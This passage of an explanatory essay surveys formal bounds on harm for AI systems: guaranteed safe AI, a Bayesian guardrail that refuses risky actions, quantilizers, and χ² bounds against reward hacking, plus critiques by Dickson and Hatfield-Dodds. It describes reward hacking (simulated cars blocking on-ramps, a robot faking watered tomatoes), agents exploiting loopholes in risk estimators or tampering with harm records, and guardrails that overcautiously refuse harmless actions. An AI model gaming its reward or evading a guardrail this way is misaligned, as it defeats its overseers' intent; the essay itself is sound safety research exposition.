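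How much harm the selection can do depends on the verifier. With complete verification at 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in the table, 65.1%. Among the networks trained with a verified loss, only SABR's and MTL-IBP's could be more robust, by at most 0.5 and 2.6 points, because an attack already reduces their accuracy to 65.6% and 67.7%. Selection with plain intervals can do much more harm. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, it would have favoured boxes close to the full region, and therefore networks close to plain IBP, although a complete verifier could certify more pictures for networks trained with smaller boxes.

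Complete verification takes too long to run on every candidate, so Kaulen and colleagues used fast verifiers to search 300 settings for each method, then ran a complete verifier on the finalists. They also searched for high clean accuracy and compared each method's settings only with one another, so the fast verifiers could not eliminate MTL-IBP even if they were biased toward IBP networks. But the search could still discard a setting whose network only a complete verifier could certify. Kaulen and colleagues also recommend that researchers focus on networks that fast verifiers can handle, which would save much computation but give loose bounds more influence over which networks people choose.

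Trying 300 settings optimizes the bound much less than adjusting every weight in a network to lower it. Still, a designer who compares certificates would never choose the student that Melis and colleagues trained without the verified loss, even though it got 73.6% of the pictures right under attack, 8.5 points above AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 65.1%. That student could be the more robust network, or a stronger attack could reduce its accuracy to far below 65.1%.

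## Bounds on harm in proposals for safe AI

A classifier's certificate is an upper bound on how often its answers are wrong, while a bound on harm would apply to the effects of an AI agent's actions. If a guardrail blocks every action whose bound is too high, it will block useful actions that would have done no harm when their bounds are loose.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI as having three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification, using the world model to predict the effects. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification forbids sequences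 that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the system must verify that the risk from each requested sequence is below a conservative limit.

The verifier produces the probability bound. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. A sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9. Their definition also allows weaker results, such as an estimate that approaches a valid bound as computing time grows. Such an estimate can be too low at any given moment, so it gives a weaker guarantee than the certificates for classifiers do.

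These guarantees are all relative to the world model. Where the model is uncertain, Dalrymple and colleagues want it to allow too many possibilities rather than too few. For human behaviour, it could list things people might do, without probabilities, and the verifier would have to check that the specification holds for each. They also say that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that is 95% for 50 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Someone also has to estimate ε, which can't be derived from the model.

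### A cautious estimate of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out how a verifier could account for uncertainty about which world model is right. They start with a list of *theories*, each a complete probabilistic account of how the data arise. Bayesian learning updates each theory's prior weight P(τ) to a posterior weight P(τ|D), given the data D. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The data must contain information about harm, but the developer doesn't have to write down a definition of it. They leave collecting such data to future work.

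One way to bound the probability of harm can be explained with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the right member is in the minority. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the right member's prediction. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method needs a rule for which ones are too implausible to count.

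Suppose three theories remain, and the agent proposes an action.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The last column adds up to 0.023, the average probability of harm. This is the natural estimate for someone who believes the weights, but it isn't an upper bound. If C is true, the probability of harm is 39 times this average. The worst case is 0.9 if C counts as plausible and 0.05 if it doesn't.

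For independent data, Bengio and colleagues use the harm probability of the theory with the largest product of weight and harm. Here that theory is C, so the estimate is 0.9. They proved that this product rule eventually stops understating the true probability, provided that the theories are all different and the true one has some prior weight. With enough independent data, the true theory τ* has the largest posterior weight. If τ̃ is the theory that the rule picks and h is the probability of harm, then

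$$P(\tau^*|D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tilde\tau|D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tau^*|D)\,h(\tau^*).$$

The first step holds because τ* has the largest weight, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by the weight of τ* gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*).

The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. Suppose C is true but still has a weight of only 0.02, and another action has a harm probability of 0.001 under A and B and 0.04 under C. Weight times harm probability is 0.0009 for A, 0.00008 for B and 0.0008 for C, so the rule picks A and understates the harm by a factor of 40. More data also tightens the estimate. If A is true and the weights of B and C fall below 0.001, the rule picks A for the original action too, and the estimate equals the true harm probability.

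### Data that depend on the agent

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent, and the true theory may never come to dominate the posterior. But with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of this posterior weight to a stock price that doesn't rise on average. Such a price has at most a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, because otherwise an investor could make money on average by buying now and selling at that point.

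For dependent data they therefore rank the theories by posterior weight. A theory stays on the list if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the theories that stay:

$$h(\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in I_\alpha}h(\tau)\qquad\text{if }\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*),$$

where I_α is the shortened list and P(τ*) is the true theory's prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every action at every time.

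In the example, A always stays, B stays if α is at most 0.082, and C stays if α is at most 0.02. If the three theories started with equal prior weights, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05/3, or 0.017, so C stays and the cap on harm is 0.9. For 93% confidence, α can be as high as 0.023, which removes C and lowers the cap to 0.05. Lowering the confidence level by two percentage points therefore makes the same action look fairly safe instead of almost certainly harmful, on the same evidence.

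A version of the bound that is easier to compute divides the largest product of weight and harm by δP(τ*). In the example it gives 0.018/0.017, or about 1.08, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1.

### The true theory's prior weight

Both theorems require the true theory to have some prior weight, and the bound for dependent data gets looser as that weight gets smaller. With three equally weighted theories, the weight is a third. If the prior instead halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it, a true theory of 100 bits has a prior weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and 95% confidence requires α below 4 × 10⁻³². Nearly every theory that the data don't flatly contradict will then stay on the list, including some that predict disaster from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues warn that simple theories of this kind can fit even an arbitrarily large dataset,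 and they list the resulting overcaution as an open problem. The designer also can't confirm that α is small enough, because the true theory's prior weight is unknown.

The guarantee fails if the true theory has no prior weight. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. As the tosses continue, the weights never settle, and each theory repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to certainty. In a safety setting, if the true probability of harm is higher than every theory on the list predicts, no value of α gives a valid bound.

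In a note introducing Bengio's blog post on this work, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), one of his co-authors agreed that obtaining the Bayesian reasoner is probably the hard part. The co-author described the goal as closer to "a safety case involving proofs" than to a formal proof of safety.

Some rival theories can also match the truth in everything the agent observes. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory about whether harm occurs and another about whether someone records it. As long as the recording works, the two fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If the recording fails, the theory about records will fit the data better, even though it concerns the wrong quantity. With a small enough α, both theories stay on the list, and a system that counts tampering with the records as harm could then avoid the first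 attempt. Caution about theories therefore also gives some protection against specification risk, but only because the list already included a theory about the right quantity.

### Explosions and refusals in a simple test

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a problem in which the options with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, each with ten yes-or-no features. An option's average reward is the number of its features that count, but the agent doesn't know which features count. At the start, all 1,024 possibilities are equally likely. An episode lasts up to 25 choices, but an explosion ends it early if a reward exceeds a limit set at about the best option's average reward. A guardrail blocks options whose estimated probability of explosion is above a threshold, and the episode also ends if all ten are blocked.

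One guardrail was given the true theory, which the others lacked. It refused only options that really were above the threshold, so any further refusals by the others were unnecessary. With a small α, the rule for dependent data refused almost everything, even at lenient thresholds, so there were few explosions but also little reward. The product rule was about as cautious, although its assumption of independent data was false here. With α close to 1, refusals were rare and explosions frequent. For values in between, the results resembled those of a guardrail that used the average over theories. The cautious rule sometimes had more explosions and less reward than the average, and sometimes the reverse. The bound therefore had no clear practical advantage in this test.

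Limiting the risk of each action also lets risk build up over many actions. Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.1. If every choice has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 choices is 93%. To keep that chance below 10%, the threshold would have to be about 0.004.

The theorem guarantees little at moderate values of α. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.00005. At larger values of α, the estimates were at or above the true probability much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for options that were not very dangerous. For options with a 50% chance of an explosion, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. Tests of such a bound should therefore check dangerous actions separately.

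### Filtering actions or minimizing the bound

A designer can use a bound on harm to block some actions or can have the agent minimize the bound, and the gap does much more damage in the second case. Suppose an agent with the three theories above has four options, with benefits in arbitrary units.

| Action | Benefit | Harm under A, B and C | Average harm | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
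| Routine action | 2 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| New action | 5 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.03 | 0.0016 | 0.03 |
| Original action | 8 | 0.001, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.023 | 0.9 |

People have performed the routine action many times, so the theories all assign it the same risk and the gap is zero. The new action is probably 20 times safer, but one implausible theory assigns it a higher probability of harm. An agent that minimizes the worst case does nothing, or chooses the routine action if it has to act. Minimizing the worst case therefore penalizes unfamiliar actions because their risk is hard to bound, just as optimizing a provable bound penalizes models that are hard to bound.

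With a filter, the agent chooses the most beneficial action whose worst case is below a threshold. A gap matters only when it moves an action across that threshold. At a threshold of 0.04, the filter allows the new action, and the gap does no harm. At 0.025, it blocks the new action, so the agent takes the routine one, which is less useful and, on average, about 13 times as likely to cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely for a related reason: satisfying them relieves the pressure to optimize further.

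But the agent still has a reason to search for beneficial actions that pass the filter by mistake. If the bound is valid for every action at once, there are none to find. A neural network's estimate of the bound may be too low for some actions, though, and an agent that tries many proposals is likely to find them. The theorem's bound errs only by overestimating risk, and an approximation can easily lose this property. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

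Doing nothing has a worst-case harm of zero here only because the example counts no harm from inaction. If the agent were running a power grid during a storm, inaction could be the most dangerous choice. An agent whose specification leaves out harm from inaction will favour doing nothing even if every bound is exact.

### Quantilizers

Some methods don't need a theory of harm. They start from a *base policy*, a way of acting that people already trust, and limit how much worse a new policy can be. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such method, the *quantilizer*, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it with the example of a system whose only task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

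A quantilizer ranks actions by a score, such as expected profit. It keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of what the base policy does, then picks one at random in the base policy's proportions. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

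This guarantee holds for every such cost, including costs nobody has thought of. If the base policy really is safe, the guarantee covers the intended target, whereas a digit classifier's certificate covers only the changes that someone specified.

Suppose the base policy is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 actions, whose scores are evenly spaced up to 1, and the highest-scoring action is catastrophic.

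| Fraction q | Average score | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base policy) | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% |

At q = 0.1, the quantilizer scores 5% below the best possible score and has ten times the base policy's risk of catastrophe. Reducing q to 0.01 adds less than 0.05 to the score and multiplies the risk by ten again. The bound is exact in this example because the catastrophe has the top score. If the catastrophe had a low score, the quantilizer would never choose it and the bound would overstate the risk.

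The scores in this example are common under the base policy, which makes the method look better than it would if they were rare. The guarantee limits the probability of rare good actions as strictly as that of rare bad ones. If an excellent solution has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a chance of at most one in 100,000 of finding it on each attempt.

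What counts as an action also matters. Suppose that harm requires the same choice five times in a row, and the base policy makes that choice 10% of the time. The base policy then causes harm once in 100,000 sequences. If the choice has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes it every time and harm is certain. The factor of ten applies to each choice separately, so it compounds to 100,000 over five choices. A quantilizer that selects whole plans avoids this compounding, but requires knowing how likely each plan is under the base policy.

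### A lower bound on true reward

In reinforcement learning, the reward that designers write down is usually a proxy for what they want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy has a correlation r with the true reward in the situations that occur under the base policy. They define *reward hacking* as optimizing the proxy in a way that yields less true reward than the base policy gets. In one simulation, the proxy for a few self-driving cars in traffic is average speed. The cars learn to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

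Let G be the new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and G̃ its gain in the proxy, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The researchers proved that

$$G\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For each pair of situation and action, the frequency under the new policy is divided by the frequency under the base policy. χ² is the average of these ratios, weighted by how often each pair occurs under the new policy, minus 1.

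A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes each action it keeps ten times as often as the base policy does, so χ² is 9. With evenly spaced scores, its gain in the proxy is 1.56 standard deviations. If r is 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.28. If r is 0.8, the bound is −0.30, so the quantilizer could be worse than the base policy. These bounds can be very loose. If the true reward were a linear function of the proxy plus independent noise, the gain at r = 0.9 would be 1.40.

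This bound is meant to be the training objective rather than a filter. Training raises the proxy reward while penalizing χ², with a larger penalty when the correlation is weaker. The base policy has a bound of zero, so any policy with a positive bound is provably better. Laidlaw and colleagues don't guarantee that training can find such a policy, and show that this guarantee is hard to give in general.

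Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty when they train on a reward learned from human preferences, the KL divergence between the new and the base policy's choice of response. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often the policies reach each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in behaviour, but it eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They proved that almost none of the penalties that compare only behaviour can give a lower bound of this kind in general.

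The other change replaces KL divergence with χ² divergence, which penalizes actions that the base policy rarely takes much more heavily. Suppose a response has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, and the new policy always gives it. The KL divergence is only 13.8 nats, but the square root of the χ² divergence is about 1,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings: traffic, diabetes, a pandemic simulation whose proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions, a chatbot, and a robot that could make every tomato plant appear watered by standing in a sprinkler. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and diabetes.

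| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on behaviour | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

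Optimizing the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the base policy every time. Training with the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and diabetes, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where the best policies were presumably far from anything the base policy did. For the tomatoes, the penalized policy beat the one trained on the true reward, so the last row isn't always the maximum.

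The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers could find only because they could measure the true reward. A designer would have to set the strength from an estimate of r. The χ² penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths, which makes choosing one less of a problem. Training also used a neural network's estimate of χ², so the objective wasn't a guaranteed bound.

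The chatbot result is weaker evidence. For a single response, the penalties on behaviour and on situations are equivalent, so only the change from KL to χ² could help. The gain over KL was 0.13, less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The "true" reward was a larger learned model, and the researchers found that a policy could exploit it too if optimized hard enough, so it isn't known how much performance the penalty gave up.

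Both guarantees also depend on the base policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all the leading language models then were trained with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base policy. Such a model predicts what people would write and gives some probability to text that no trusted person would produce. A bound relative to this model limits how far training moves from predicted human behaviour, which may be less safe than the behaviour of people one trusts.

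### The dispute over world models and specifications

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can produce a useful bound on harm in the real world. The main critiques are Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Hatfield-Dodds's *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

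Several of their objections are about bounding the wrong quantity. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified that the Perseverance lander's software was free of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing on Mars. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so a perfect proof about the software would not reduce the other 80%. Hatfield-Dodds says a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

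Ammann accepts that the guarantee is about a model. She answers that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one lets people inspect them. She would also monitor the system in use and switch to a safer backup when observations stop matching the model. This helps if the mismatch shows up before any harm occurs. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but replies that it would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That objection applies to an absolute guarantee, but monitoring is still useful when the guarantee depends on a model.

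The specification can also describe the wrong quantity. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, where a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context. Ammann agrees that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do. She would apply it to areas such as power grids and supply chains, where designers can specify which states to avoid without defining harm in general. To stop an AI from hiding something dangerous in a solution, she would require a proof that no other solution meets the specification. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information.

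Dickson's last objection is that a proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. A customer can't tell whether a proof about a chatbot applies to the system they are connected to. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware as a remedy. In this case the proof again bounds the wrong quantity, but better engineering could fix the problem, while it couldn't fix a vague concept of harm.

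Dickson objects that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. He adds that nobody could measure the body's starting state in enough detail. Ammann replies that a bound needs to be correct but not precise. One could show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. Because this bound is looser, the test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

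Her example reduces the computation by testing whether a sequence can enter cells, not whether it is harmful. Even a perfect test of entry would bound only the chance of infection, and Dickson had pointed out that a sequence can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into a cell's DNA. A verifier could therefore approve a dangerous sequence without making any error about infection. To cover other routes to harm, the model would have to reject more sequences, and the bound would get looser again.

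Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. This would be a serious objection to certifying the model itself, but Ammann answers that the verifier doesn't need to analyze the model's parameters because it checks the model's outputs against the world model. In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds still called it "risible" to claim that bounds on the real world can be both sound and non-vacuous. He would like to see a demonstration project. Ammann offers possible applications but no worked-out bound for a complex physical system.

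They also disagree about timing. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not with models and specifications until it was too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to help experts write models and specifications too. AI has since become much better at mathematics, which makes the verifier more practical, but a stronger prover can't detect omissions in a model of human biology.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggested a much simpler rule for the DNA machine in a comment on Ammann's post. A board of biosafety experts would keep a list of safe sequences, and the machine would make only those. A verifier could check this exactly, with no model of the human body. The machine would also refuse every new sequence, however harmless or useful, until the board had approved it.
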